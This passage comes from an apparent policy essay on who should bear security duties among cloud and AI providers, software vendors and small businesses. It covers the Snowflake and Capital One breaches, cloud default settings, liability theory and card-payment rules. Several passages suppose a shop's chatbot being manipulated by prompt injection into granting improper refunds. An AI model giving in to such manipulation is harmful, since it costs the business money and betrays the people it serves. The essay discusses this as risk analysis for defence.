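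In late October 2025, Judge Brian Morris largely refused to dismiss the cases. He found that consumers had shown enough harm to sue (Bloomberg Law, *Snowflake Fails to Defeat Consumer Class Action Over Data Breach*, 2025). The consumers argue that the thefts would not have happened if Snowflake's clients had used MFA. Parents and students in Los Angeles could pursue claims of negligence and consumer protection violations. Claims also continued against two of Snowflake's clients, Ticketmaster and the loan marketplace LendingTree (Grande, *Snowflake, Clients Can't Escape MDL Over Cloud Data Breach*, 2025).

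Under these rulings, Snowflake could not get out of the case at the start by arguing that MFA was its clients' job, and the clients could not get out by blaming Snowflake. The rulings do not mean that Snowflake or its clients were negligent, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case generally assumes that the plaintiffs' version of the facts is true and considers whether it would amount to a legal claim. The plaintiffs still have to prove their version.

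LendingTree also tried to send the claims to private arbitration under its terms of use. The court refused because the company had not told people clearly enough about the arbitration clause, according to Bloomberg Law's *LendingTree Barred From Arbitrating Snowflake Data Breach Claims* (2025). A small business that relies on the terms at the bottom of its website to protect it from customers' claims could have the same problem.

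Some of Snowflake's clients have settled. Advance Auto Parts, a car-parts chain, agreed to pay $10 million and Neiman Marcus $3.5 million, and the judge gave final approval in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Advance Auto, Neiman Marcus Settle Snowflake Data Breach Suits* (2025). Two months later, the court permanently dismissed the Advance Auto plaintiffs' claims against Snowflake at both sides' request, according to the US District Court for the District of Montana's *Order Granting Joint Motion to Dismiss Claims by Advance Auto Plaintiffs* (2025). The Neiman Marcus claims against Snowflake ended the same day. As with Capital One, the customer paid the announced settlement and the cloud provider left the case without a ruling on its conduct.

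The rest of the litigation is unresolved. A class settlement with AT&T was pending in December 2025. On 6 August 2026, the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* (2026) added a Kentucky man's claim against AT&T to the pretrial proceedings in Montana. National Case Alert, a website that recruits clients for such lawsuits, reported that Snowflake and Ticketmaster had not settled as of April 2026. The site has a reason to keep readers interested in the case, but its report is consistent with the court papers.

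Similar litigation followed the breach of MOVEit, a file-transfer program, which also exposed the data of many companies' customers. *MOVEit Data Breach MDL Advances With Slimmed Frame* (Grande, 2025) reports that in August 2025 a Massachusetts judge let negligence claims proceed against both the software's maker and four groups of companies that used it. Snowflake's lawyer had argued that the Snowflake and MOVEit cases were not comparable, but at this early stage both judges have kept the supplier and its business customers as defendants.

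### Were 99% of failures the customer's fault?

People who defend the cloud industry's division of duties often cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner: "Through 2025, 99% of cloud security failures will be the customer's fault." The forecast appears in *Is the Cloud Secure?* (Panetta, 2019), an article on Gartner's website that gives no data or method for it. The article was meant to reassure chief information officers that fear of the cloud should not delay their projects, and to persuade them to manage their own cloud use better.

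The number was also not new. IT World Canada's *Why cloud security is everyone's business* quotes an earlier Gartner forecast of 95% through 2020, and CIS's *Cloud Security and the Shared Responsibility Model* (2020) quotes "at least 95%" through 2022. Gartner may have had good reasons for the changes, but repeating much the same forecast with later end dates makes it look more like an expert's rule of thumb than a measurement.

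The rule of thumb probably describes fairly accurately how attackers get in. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons* identifies stolen credentials and misconfiguration as the main ways into cloud systems, and the shared responsibility model makes customers responsible for accounts and settings. As a cloud provider, Google benefits from this explanation, but both large breaches fit it.

The word "fault" is a problem because, if the rule makes every setting the customer's job, every failure that involves a setting is the customer's fault by definition. That is true even if the default was unsafe, the warning was hard to find or a competitor had removed the danger altogether.

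The percentage is also a poor guide to whether customers are getting safer. Suppose there are 1,000 cloud failures in a year, 990 caused by customers and 10 by providers. If providers halved their own failures, the customers' share would rise from 99% to 99.5%, although almost nothing would have changed for customers. If providers instead introduced safer defaults that prevented 600 of the customers' failures, the total would fall from 1,000 to 400, but the customers' share would fall only to 97.5%.

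In Security Boulevard's *Is Your Fate In the Cloud?* (2021), Anton Chuvakin, a former Gartner analyst who had moved to Google Cloud, accepted the 99% figure and said it matched his experience. But he took it as a sign that something needed fixing, because cloud providers have more money, knowledge and staff to deal with difficult security problems than their customers do. He joked that a customer could lower the percentage by choosing an incompetent provider, which would cause more of the failures itself.

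Chuvakin's alternative is "shared fate". The provider would set up a safe starting environment, guide the customer afterwards, sometimes limit what the customer can do, and help through insurance if something goes wrong. Google sells services along these lines, so this is partly a sales pitch. His question about resources is still a good one, and it can't be answered with the 99% figure.

If all 165 organisations had lost data in the Snowflake thefts, blaming whoever held the setting would attribute 165 failures to customers and none to Snowflake. But preventing the thefts would have taken either 165 separate decisions by customers or one decision by Snowflake to stop accepting a password alone. Some accounts belong to automated programs, which cannot confirm a login on a phone, so Snowflake would have had to offer them another method and give customers time to switch. The change would also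 have protected customers who never read the security guidance.

The customers still bear some of the blame. Capital One chose the permissions of its own firewall, and no provider could have known for certain which files that firewall should read. A provider is well placed to fix mistakes that many customers make in the same way, but it is much less able to fix one that depends on how a particular customer runs its business.

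### What the large victims tell a small business

Capital One had internal auditors, a board and detailed logs, and many of Snowflake's customers were large enough to employ security specialists. So assigning a task to customers does not ensure that they do it, even when they can afford experts. The furniture shop has no experts and should not be expected to do more than a bank.

The shop is not necessarily in more danger than the bank was. Large firms have complicated systems, thousands of accounts and data that attract skilled thieves. A shop that uses finished software doesn't have to configure a firewall role or protect 700 folders. Breaches at famous companies also reach the news and the courts far more often than breaches at furniture shops, so we can learn little from these cases about how often small firms make similar mistakes.

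The Snowflake thefts are the more useful warning for a small business, because an old password without multi-factor authentication (MFA) is just as dangerous on its chatbot account as on a large company's database. Many small firms still don't use MFA. Replacing old passwords and turning on MFA is easier for them than for a large company, which first has to find the accounts it has forgotten.

An error like Capital One's is more likely to happen at the shop's vendor than at the shop itself. If the vendor builds its chatbot on a rented cloud, the vendor is the cloud customer and chooses the permissions that protect the shop's order records. The shop cannot see or correct those permissions. A vendor can also expose its customers in other ways. In 2025, thieves used credentials stolen from the chatbot product Salesloft Drift to enter its customers' systems.

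A company's size matters even more after a breach. Capital One paid $270 million in fines and settlements and stayed in business. It also had the logs it needed to determine what the intruder had taken. A small firm may not have those logs, particularly if its provider charges extra for them.

The shop's chatbot also resembles Capital One's firewall in that both take requests from strangers and hold credentials for private data, so an outsider who can manipulate either one gets whatever access its credentials allow. Microsoft's current guidance makes customers responsible for "mitigating prompt injection risks" in their AI applications, which the furniture shop cannot do reliably. Narrower permissions would limit the damage even if nobody detected the attack. But a chatbot that shares the support staff's connection, as the one from Gorgias does, can have narrower permissions than the staff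 only if the vendor builds a separate connection for it.

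## What happened when cloud providers changed their default settings?

Amazon and Snowflake at first let customers choose whether to use the settings that would have stopped or hindered these thefts. Each company later began making the safer setting the default. Comparing adoption before and after the change provides a rough natural experiment on whether it works better to advise customers or to change the setting for them.

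Most of the figures come from Datadog, which sells software for monitoring cloud systems and studies its customers' settings every year. Datadog admits in *State of AWS Security* (2022) that using its own customers biases the results, but it considers them representative because the customers vary widely in size, industry and experience. That seems too generous, since firms that pay for monitoring probably look after their settings better than most. For example, Amazon's service for running large groups of programs keeps no audit logs by default, yet nearly three-quarters of the groups in Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) had them. A furniture shop with no security staff is more likely to keep the default settings.

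### Amazon's metadata service

In November 2019, four months after Capital One announced its breach, AWS released a second version of the metadata service from which the intruder had obtained the bank's credentials. The new version requires a program to request a token first and then include it in every query. An outsider who can only make a firewall pass on simple requests usually can't do that. But AWS kept the old version running, and customers were protected only if they turned it off on each machine.

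In September 2022, almost three years after the new version's release, only 7% of the rented machines in Datadog's sample enforced it, while the rest still accepted the old one. The share enforcing the new version rose to 21% in 2023, according to Datadog (2023), and to 32% in 2024. Tafani-Dereeper (2025), in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*, puts it at one in two. The wording suggests that this is the share of all machines, but it could be the average per organisation, which was already 47% in 2024. In that case, there would have been hardly any progress in the final year.

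AWS began to change its defaults in late 2022, just after Datadog collected its first figures. It let the templates that customers use to start new machines enforce the new version, and turned this on for Amazon Linux 2023, a popular template. In March 2024 it added a setting that enforces the new version on all future machines in a region. This makes enforcement more convenient, but customers still have to turn the setting on. According to Tafani-Dereeper, new machines often still accepted both versions in 2025.

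Adoption grew by two or three percentage points a year while AWS relied on advice, and by about 14 points a year once it started changing defaults. The advice came after one of the industry's most famous breaches, so people should have been more likely to follow it than most security advice.

In Datadog's 2024 data, 42% of machines started in the previous two weeks enforced the new version, compared with 10% of those more than a year old. A new default usually applies only to new machines, so someone has to change the existing ones.

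For many of those machines, the change would have been easy. Datadog found that on 70% of machines, programs had used only the new version during the previous two weeks. Since 32% of machines already enforced it, customers could apparently have turned off the old version on another 38%, more than half of the unprotected machines, without breaking anything. The true share is probably a little lower, because a two-week check can miss a program that runs once a month. These customers had already done the difficult part, updating their software, but hadn't changed the setting that would have protected them.

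### How much of the rise was due to the defaults?

Some of the rise would probably have happened anyway. Datadog attributes it to both wider awareness and AWS's changes, and other security habits improved during the same period without any new default that Datadog mentions.

One of these habits concerns GitHub Actions, which many programmers use to test and install their software automatically. It can log in to a company's cloud with either a stored key or a safer, short-lived credential. The share of organisations that used only short-lived credentials with AWS rose from 37% in 2024 to 54% in 2026, about 8.5 points a year, according to Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026). If awareness had the same effect on the metadata service, it could explain more than half of the yearly gain there.

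That estimate is probably too high. Short-lived credentials are also easier to manage, so programmers have a reason besides security to switch, whereas turning off the old metadata service brings no such benefit. Advice seems to have worked less well for stored keys elsewhere. The share of AWS users with access keys more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026, although Datadog warned about old keys throughout. Advice seems to work best when the safer method also saves the customer effort.

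Quoted in Datadog's 2024 study, the cloud security specialist Houston Hopkins called AWS's safer defaults the most impactful change but expected enforcement of the new version to level off soon. The 2025 figure doesn't show this yet.

Even full adoption would not correct excessive permissions, which also contributed to the Capital One theft. AWS can't easily fix these with a default. In 2024, 17.6% of AWS machines had too much access to data, such as permission to read everything in the customer's storage.

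### File storage and Power Apps

Amazon's S3 service stores files in folders called buckets. If a customer makes a bucket public by mistake, anyone on the internet can read it, and many well-known leaks have happened this way. Amazon offers a block that prevents this, and has applied it to new buckets by default since April 2023. The share of buckets with the block rose from 73% in 2023 to 79% in 2024, which Datadog (2024) credits to providers turning such protections on by default, and then levelled off in 2025. Tafani-Dereeper points out that the new default doesn't cover buckets created before April 2023.

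The share of buckets that were actually public fell only slightly, from about 2% in 2022 to 1.5% in 2023 and 1.48% in 2024. Most of the newly blocked buckets would presumably have stayed private anyway, and most of the open ones were probably either old or public on purpose, for example to hold the images on a website. The default may still have prevented accidents that would otherwise have raised the share, but these figures can't show that.

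Microsoft made a similar change in November 2023, when Azure began blocking public access by default for new storage accounts. The share of Azure's storage containers that were public fell from 5% to 2.6% in a year. Keeping new containers private could explain the whole drop only if the total number of containers had almost doubled. Cloud storage does grow fast, and Datadog's customer base may have changed, but some customers probably also made old public containers private or deleted them. Datadog calls such defaults "extremely powerful", which goes further than these figures justify.

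Microsoft's Power Apps is closer to what a small business might use, because it lets people build websites and apps with little or no programming. In August 2021, the security firm UpGuard reported that 47 organisations had exposed about 38 million records through websites built with it. The records included vaccination appointments and job applicants' Social Security numbers. Strangers could read a site's lists of data unless the customer had switched on a separate permission setting. According to UpGuard, Microsoft first replied that the product was working as designed, then switched the setting on by default for new sites and released a tool for checking old ones.

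"Exposed" means that strangers could have read the records, not that anyone stole them. Without figures from later years, it is unclear from this case how well the new default worked. But Microsoft's own sites were among those exposed, so the setting was evidently easy to miss even for people with expert colleagues.

### Snowflake's moving deadline

Snowflake went further than AWS and decided to stop accepting passwords alone from both new and existing customers. It made MFA the default for accounts created from October 2024. It then announced, as part of a voluntary pledge to the US cybersecurity agency CISA, that it would block all password-only logins by November 2025. Snowflake later postponed the deadline by almost a year.

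| Who must stop using a password alone | First plan | Plan since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People logging in on Snowflake's own website | August 2025 | September 2025 to January 2026 |
| People logging in through other software | August 2025 | August to October 2026 |
| Automated programs | November 2025 | August to October 2026 |

Much of the delay came from other companies' software. Many customers connect Snowflake to tools such as Power BI, which turn data into charts, and some of these could log in only with a password. Snowflake (2025) describes interviews with more than 100 customers, who asked to keep such tools working and to use the MFA methods they already had. In response, the company added authenticator apps, passkeys (which let people confirm a login the way they unlock their device) and access tokens that can replace a password in older software.

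Snowflake also kept changing the schedule. It replaced its first requirement for MFA on the website with a later one, and for a time it planned to end the exemption for other tools by March 2026. In October 2025 it combined the early stages and moved the last one to between August and October 2026. According to Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins*, customers had found the earlier timetable too complicated.

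Snowflake required MFA on its website before extending the requirement to existing users who logged in through other software. In the meantime, those users needed only a password. This was convenient for an office that made its sales charts in Power BI, but a thief with a stolen password could log in the same way. Thieves were already using customers' passwords in April 2024, so password-only logins were due to remain possible for up to two and a half years after the attacks began.

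Forgotten passwords are another weakness. Snowflake's *Strong Authentication Hub*, the guide to a tool that finds accounts at risk, describes employees who log in through their company's central system but still have an old Snowflake password. A thief who finds that password could log in and set up MFA on their own device. Requiring MFA therefore works better if someone also deletes unused passwords.

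It is unclear whether Snowflake has finished. The second stage, for new users, was under way in June 2026, according to Keboola's *Snowflake Key-Pair Authentication* (2026). Keboola, whose software moves data into and out of Snowflake, scheduled the final stage for 7 to 14 September on the accounts it runs. But Snowflake sets a separate date for each account, and its *The New Strong Authentication Hub* (2026) offers an extension to those who need more time. Some accounts may therefore still accept a password alone, even though the scheduled period ended in October. Trial accounts are exempt, as are "reader" accounts, which customers use to share data with outsiders.

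Snowflake had earlier called MFA its clients' responsibility. It described the change in 2026 as part of its "shared destiny model with customers", which is close to Chuvakin's "shared fate".

### What a forced change can break

Keboola's *Action Required* (2026) warned customers that any automated job still using a password would fail once Snowflake enforced the final stage of its MFA requirement, because automated programs can't use MFA. Customers who hadn't already replaced those passwords would then have to do so under time pressure, with no chance to test the change first.

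Some of these jobs are hard to find. Keboola explains that an important data transfer may depend on a password that no person has used for months. It fixed what it could see and expected most projects to be unaffected, but it couldn't rule out that it had missed some connections. It also moved its own date from August to September, because many customers would be on holiday in August and unable to fix a problem or ask for help.

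A change like this could badly affect a small business. Suppose the furniture shop paid a freelancer three years ago to automate copying each day's orders into a spreadsheet for the warehouse. If the login stops working, the shop may not notice until customers ask where their tables are, and the freelancer may be hard to reach. The owner would also have ignored the warning emails if they mentioned "legacy service users" but not orders.

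The risk of breaking existing programs is a good reason to give customers time and tell them exactly what will stop working, but a weaker reason to leave the old setting in place for everyone. The provider can apply the safer default to new customers immediately, since they have nothing to break, and use its own records to find the existing customers who would be affected. By Datadog's count, 70% of AWS machines already used only the new metadata service, so AWS could have switched most of those with little risk and contacted the owners of the other 30%. It would have needed a quick way to reverse the change for programs that run rarely.

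Snowflake's extensions deal with the same problem, but they leave the customers who most need more time exposed the longest. Those customers are likely to have old software and few staff. An extension is safer if it covers only the job that would break and ends on a fixed date.

### The keys that come with AI services

Companies that host AI models also have to choose defaults. A program needs a credential to send requests to a model. The simplest kind is a long-lived key, a string of characters that works until someone replaces it. Microsoft's Azure creates such keys automatically with each new AI resource. Datadog found in 2026 that 97% of organisations using the service left this default unchanged.

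The figures for Azure's competitors are much lower. Long-lived keys were used by 17% of organisations using Amazon Bedrock and nearly half of those using Google's Gemini. The gap probably overstates how much more often Azure's customers depend on such keys, because the Azure figure counts every organisation that has them available, including any that never use them. But unused keys are still dangerous, because a thief who finds one can use it.

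A thief with a stolen key can run the model at the customer's expense or sell the access to others. In Datadog's 2024 study, the security researcher Ian Ahl reported that attackers who steal cloud keys were increasingly looking for AI models they could use. The furniture shop would face this risk mainly if it built its own chatbot, because a coding agent might write the key into the code, and anyone who saw the code could copy it. The shop could then receive a large bill, though the thief couldn't necessarily read its orders, which need a separate credential.

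Datadog recommends short-lived credentials, which the cloud service issues to a program automatically. These work best when the program also runs in that cloud. A shop whose website runs elsewhere may still need a key, so Microsoft couldn't abolish keys entirely. But it could create new AI resources without keys and let customers request one if they need it.

Such a change would be easier to make now than later. In Datadog's sample, the share of organisations using Azure's AI services rose from 11% to 16% in the year to September 2026, so roughly a third of current users probably started during that year. A different default would have reached them before they had any software that depended on the keys.

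## By what test should a safety duty be given to one party or another?

Microsoft is the obvious party to handle the default keys on Azure, because it creates them. Most duties are harder to assign. In the furniture shop's case, the owner knows the returns policy, the vendor wrote the refund tool, and the model provider knows how often its model gives in to a persistent customer.

There are four plausible tests for deciding who should take on a duty:

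- control: who can change the part of the system that matters?
- information: who knows most about the risk?
- cost: who can prevent the harm most cheaply?
- capacity: who can carry out the duty at all?

### Control and information

Cloud contracts mostly make whoever controls a setting responsible for it. In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) applies a subtler version of this test to AI. A developer chooses what the model learns to aim for, a deployer chooses its instructions and safeguards, and a user chooses what to type. Hilbert would hold each responsible according to how specific their choices were and how well they could foresee the harm. The maker of a fair die chooses which numbers are possible, though not which one comes up. Similarly, a model provider chooses how to train the model and may know that it tends to give in to customers, even though it doesn't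 choose the words in which a chatbot grants an improper refund.

Control is an inadequate test on its own, because someone usually decided earlier who would have it. Snowflake's customers controlled multi-factor authentication only because Snowflake had made it optional. If control were the only test, a provider could get rid of any duty by adding a setting for it.

It would be wrong to give a party a duty without the power to perform it. Rosenzweig (2013) observes in *Cybersecurity and the Least Cost Avoider* that internet service providers could stop malicious traffic more easily than their users can, but believe the law restricts what they may do. He thinks it would be "unjust in the extreme" to make them liable without giving them the authority to act.

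Information is a better guide where one party knows something it can't easily pass on. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, advise each organisation to take on the risk tasks for which it has enough information or capability to act, or substantially more than others in the chain. They include tasks for which it could develop the capability, so a large provider can't escape a duty by choosing not to investigate. But some information is easy to pass on. The owner can type the returns policy into the vendor's settings in ten minutes, and the vendor's software can then apply it.

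### Cost and capacity

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the best-known version of the cost test, which assigns the duty to the "cheapest cost avoider". According to Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998), Calabresi thought that accident law should, apart from doing justice, minimise the total cost of accidents, prevention, insurance and administration. The duty therefore goes to whoever could prevent future accidents for the least money, even if someone else caused the last one.

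Rosenzweig explains the idea with a railway whose engines throw sparks onto farmers' hay. Fitting spark arrestors would cost the railway $100,000, while each farmer would lose $5,000 by leaving the land beside the track empty. Fixing the engines is therefore cheaper only if there are more than 20 farmers. Rosenzweig puts the threshold at 100, which fits the $1,000 loss he mentions earlier but not the $5,000. He suspects that software makers resemble a railway with a great many farmers, but he calls this an empirical question because making code safer also slows innovation.

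Often nobody knows which party can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. For such cases, Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, suggest putting the cost on the party that can most easily get the lowest-cost party to act. A vendor can influence thousands of shops with one discount, warning or required setting, whereas a furniture shop has almost no way to influence OpenAI. So when the costs are unclear, the duty should usually start with the larger company. Calabresi and Melamed also treat fairness and the distribution of wealth as separate grounds for deciding who bears a cost, so the cheapest arrangement isn't automatically the right one.

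Unlike the other tests, capacity can only rule parties out. A duty prevents nothing if the party that holds it can't perform it. The table applies all four tests to a shop that has bought a finished chatbot.

| Duty | Control | Information | Lowest cost | Can the shop do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model to resist prompt injection | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider | No |
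| Keep the returns policy correct | Shop | Shop | Shop | Yes |
| Make sure the chatbot account uses MFA | Vendor and shop | Vendor and shop | Vendor | Yes |
| Stop a run of odd refunds on Sunday night | Vendor and shop | Vendor has the records, shop knows what is normal | Vendor | No |

The tests give the same result for the first two duties. The shop could turn on MFA itself, but the vendor can require it for every customer by refusing logins without it. Handling the Sunday refunds takes knowledge from both the shop and the vendor. The shop can provide its share in advance by entering a daily cap, which the vendor's software then enforces overnight.

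### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 10,000 shops use chatbots built on the same model, and a filter would block a common refund trick for a year, until thieves find a way round it. The provider could build the filter once for $2 million, or each shop could set up its own for $1,500, a total of $15 million. Having the provider build it is cheaper if at least 1,334 shops need it.

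Suppose each shop has a 2% chance of losing $20,000 to the trick, an expected loss of $400. Schäfer and Schönenberger describe a rule from the American judge Learned Hand, under which someone is negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. A shop that declines to spend $1,500 to avoid an expected loss of $400 is therefore not negligent. But if all 10,000 shops make this sensible decision, they can expect to lose $4 million in total, which a $2 million filter would have prevented. So if the shops have the duty, either nobody has a filter or everyone pays far too much for one.

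An owner may not buy the filter for $250, even though in theory everyone would gain from the sale, because the owner can't tell a good filter from a bad one and may not think about refund tricks until the first theft. Rosenzweig makes a similar point about software buyers, who know less than the seller and can't easily organise to bargain with it.

Deciding which records the chatbot may read, by contrast, costs the business owner less than it costs the provider. An owner who knows the business might need an hour, worth $50, while the provider would have to study every shop separately, at perhaps $600 each.

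| Task | Provider does it | Shops do it |
|---|---|---|
| Build the filter | $2 million | $15 million |
| Decide which records the chatbot may read | $6 million | $500,000 |

The provider can use the same filter for every shop, but it can't make a single decision for all of them when the right choice depends on how each shop works. It can still make that decision easier. If the provider spent $200,000 on a clear settings page that cut each owner's time from an hour to 15 minutes, the total cost would fall to $325,000. For many duties, the cheapest arrangement is probably for the provider to build the options and let the shop choose among them.

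### Three positions

Under the traditional approach, familiar from Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, customers are responsible for their own settings and providers for good documentation. This leaves customers free to use a product as they like. Hilbert also accepts that a clear warning about a rare failure can shift responsibility from a designer to a user. But a warning helps only a user who can act on it, and cloud customers were slow to follow advice even after famous breaches.

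The US cybersecurity agency CISA takes nearly the opposite view. In its "secure by design" guidance, first published in 2023 with partner agencies in several countries, it asks software makers to take responsibility for their customers' security. Products should arrive with safe settings switched on, and features such as MFA and security logs should not cost extra. CISA would also replace "hardening guides", which list the settings a customer must tighten, with "loosening guides", which explain the risk of relaxing each one, so that an owner who never opens the guide still has the safer settings. According to the think tank CNAS (2022), the large companies that build and run digital systems have for decades tended to pass the cost of security on to others, which is the problem CISA's approach is meant to solve.

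Google Cloud's "shared fate", under which the provider keeps helping customers with their share of the work, lies between the two. CISA's guidance is mostly about the product a company ships, while shared fate describes a continuing relationship, which suits AI well because models and attacks change after the sale. But under Google's version, the provider decides how much of the customer's risk to share. A shop that loses $4,000 in refunds would still bear the loss unless a contract or an insurance policy covered it.

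### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries who was responsible for addressing 24 AI risks. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Experts rated only risks within their expertise, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. For each risk, they scored seven kinds of party from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible").

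The experts gave developers of general-purpose models median responsibility scores of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and did the same for "governance actors", such as governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated deployers moderately to highly responsible for many risks. Members of the public affected by AI mostly scored 2 or 3, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable. One expert wrote that developers' choices, including default settings, directly affect what the system produces. Another compared AI with social media, where individuals share false information but the platforms are the best place to intervene.

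Some experts disagreed, particularly about the risks that matter most to a shop. One considered the deployer primarily responsible for privacy, because it decides what data to collect, which suppliers to use, how long to keep records and what to promise customers. Another called it "wrong-headed" to make model developers responsible for security, because the weakness is in the whole system around the model. A third said that the user of a general-purpose tool, such as a knife, can become more responsible than its maker.

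The study is good evidence that experts want large developers to do more, but weaker evidence about any particular duty. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, and acknowledge that they did not ask about them separately. An expert who thought developers *could* prevent a harm and one who thought they *caused* it might both have answered 5. The researchers also didn't ask what prevention would cost or whether it would work.

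It also had no category for small firms. The furniture shop would count as both a deployer, because it offers an AI service to customers, and a user, because it relies on the system without modifying it much. Many of the 24 risks, such as weapons and dangerous capabilities, also have little to do with the shop. Saeri and colleagues argue that deployers would act too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the most severe harms. That is a strong reason to give developers the duty to prevent bioweapons, but it has little bearing on who should have duties related to refunds.

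About 45% of the experts who named an employer type worked at universities, and only 4% at frontier AI companies. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, though Saeri and colleagues state that the bank did not influence the results. Banks use other companies' AI, so they benefit if the duties fall on developers.

### Objections to giving providers more duties

If the provider paid for every improper refund, the shop's owner would have little reason to read a weekly sample of conversations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues more generally that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that bears none of the loss will tend to do too little to prevent it. The best solution is to leave the shop responsible for its own choices, such as the refund limit. Hilbert would likewise shift responsibility towards a deployer that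 removes a model's safeguards.

This works well for refunds, because the shop loses its own money, but less well for a leaked address, which mostly harms the customer. In the model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), deployers that bear only a fraction of the harm always check too little. Suppose an hour of checking costs the owner $25 and prevents $60 of expected harm, of which the shop would bear a third. The owner would save only $20 and so would skip the check, even though it is worth doing. Moving duties to the provider doesn't solve this, because a provider that bears none of the harm has the same incentive to check too little, and its neglect affects many more people.

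Providers also know too little about each business. A good settings page can collect much of what they need, such as the returns policy and the largest normal refund, but some knowledge doesn't fit into settings. An owner may know that a regular customer who complains about everything is always honest, but couldn't write a rule that accepts that customer's complaints and rejects those of a thief who behaves the same way.

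Shops already lose time and money when protection is missing, so higher prices are a weaker objection than they seem. In the worked example, the provider could recover its costs by charging each shop $200, half the loss that the filter prevents. But the filter is worth its cost only if enough shops are at risk. If only 4,000 of the 10,000 let their chatbots issue refunds, the $2 million filter would prevent only $1.6 million in losses, and the other 6,000 would be paying for protection they didn't need.

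Blocking legitimate conversations can cost more than the filter itself. Suppose each of the 10,000 shops has 30 conversations a day and the filter wrongly stops 1% of them, or 3,000 a day across all shops. If each one costs a shop $5 in lost sales or staff time, the total is about $5.5 million a year, more than the $4 million in thefts. At an error rate of 0.1%, the cost falls to about $550,000, and the filter is worthwhile again. A duty to block attacks therefore also needs a limit on wrongly blocked conversations.

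CISA's approach would let customers loosen the filter after being told the risk. That would help a garden centre whose chatbot refuses to discuss weedkiller. It would also let an owner irritated by a few complaints turn the filter off entirely, perhaps without understanding what else it was blocking.

A duty to look for misuse gives a provider a reason to read more conversations, which threatens the privacy of the shop's customers. Automatic checks that keep no text avoid much of this problem, and the vendor often stores the conversations anyway. But some attacks, like the Snowflake thefts, can be spotted only by looking across many business customers, which requires keeping some information about each.

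Concentration of power is the most serious objection in the long run. If three or four companies decide what every shop's chatbot may do, a lawful but unpopular business could lose access to all of them at once. The Delphi experts rated power centralisation among the five most severe risks, even though they assigned the most responsibility to the same companies whose power worried them. One answer is for regulators or standards bodies to define the duties and for providers only to carry them out. This fails if the companies have too much influence over the rules. Saeri and colleagues warn that competition tempts developers to press for weaker regulation, in which case companies and regulators could fail together.

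Finally, the duties could overwhelm small application vendors. A vendor with 200 customers would have to charge each of them $10,000 to pay for a $2 million filter, so only large vendors would survive. A small vendor could instead use its platform provider's filter, but that would make it more dependent on a large company. The rules could also ask less of small vendors, but their customers would then have less protection, and a shop owner comparing two chatbots probably wouldn't notice the difference.

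Makers of open-weight models can train a model carefully and publish its weaknesses, but they can't update a downloaded copy or stop someone from removing its safeguards. Hilbert suggests that adequate warnings could move responsibility to whoever deploys and uses such a model, without stifling open development. That is reasonable when the deployer is a bank or a hosting company, but a furniture shop that runs the model itself can't perform the duty. The shop would be safer with a host that takes on the filtering, or with a chatbot that has no access to money or order records.

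### What card payments suggest

Small shops already leave one dangerous job, handling customers' card numbers, to specialists. The major card companies require every business that handles card data to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). They enforce it mainly through a chain of contracts that runs from the card companies through banks and processors to the shop.

If the furniture shop stored card numbers on its own server, it would have to answer a self-assessment questionnaire with more than 200 items. Most small online shops avoid this by using a hosted payment page:

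1. The customer clicks "pay" on the shop's website.
2. The browser opens a page run by a payment processor, or shows the processor's form in a frame on the shop's page.
3. The customer types the card number, which goes directly to the processor.
4. The processor gets approval from the customer's bank and tells the shop that the payment has gone through.

The shop never receives the card number, so it usually qualifies for a much shorter questionnaire of roughly 30 items. These include changing default passwords, installing updates, having the website scanned for weaknesses, and keeping a plan for incidents. The shop must also keep a list of its payment suppliers, check each year that they comply with the standard, and know which duties belong to whom.

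This division is sensible by the four tests. The processor controls the payment page, knows the attacks and can protect thousands of shops with one system, while the shop keeps tasks it can mostly manage.

Using a hosted payment page clearly protects against one kind of theft, because thieves can't steal card numbers from a shop that doesn't have them. Its effect on card fraud as a whole is harder to measure. Shops that choose hosted pages may differ from those that don't, and criminals have adapted by planting code on shops' websites that can show customers a fake payment form before they reach the real one.

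Even in this mature system, the rule-makers responded to these attacks by first giving small shops a duty that many could not perform, then letting them pass much of it to someone who could. A new version of the standard would have required even shops with the short questionnaire to manage and monitor the code on their payment pages from the end of March 2025. In January 2025, the standard's council removed these tasks from the short questionnaire and instead told shops to confirm that their sites were not susceptible to such attacks, which many owners would be no better able to do. The council then clarified that a shop with an embedded payment form could rely on confirmation from its processor.

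A rule on card fraud offers some evidence that shifting losses from one party to another can change behaviour. From October 2015, the shop or card issuer that had not adopted chip technology generally bore the losses from counterfeit cards used in American shops. Visa reported that by 2018 this type of fraud had fallen by more than 70% at shops with chip terminals. The chips themselves caused much of this drop, and some thieves moved to online fraud, so the figure doesn't show how much the change in liability achieved alone.

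Card payments are an imperfect comparison for AI, for three reasons. A card number is a single, easily recognised secret that the shop doesn't need, whereas a chatbot is useless without the shop's returns policy and order records. A processor does nearly the same job for every shop, but the correct answer to a question about a damaged table depends on which shop sold it. Card companies can impose one standard because a shop that breaks it may lose the ability to take cards. No AI company or group has comparable power over every chatbot, and the objection about concentration is a good reason not to want any of them to have it.

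The part that transfers best is keeping the dangerous item away from both the shop and the model. A chatbot could request a refund but not issue one, and the payment processor's ordinary code could refuse anything above the owner's daily cap. This would limit the loss from a successful trick even if every filter failed, but it would not stop the chatbot from promising a customer free delivery to Alaska.

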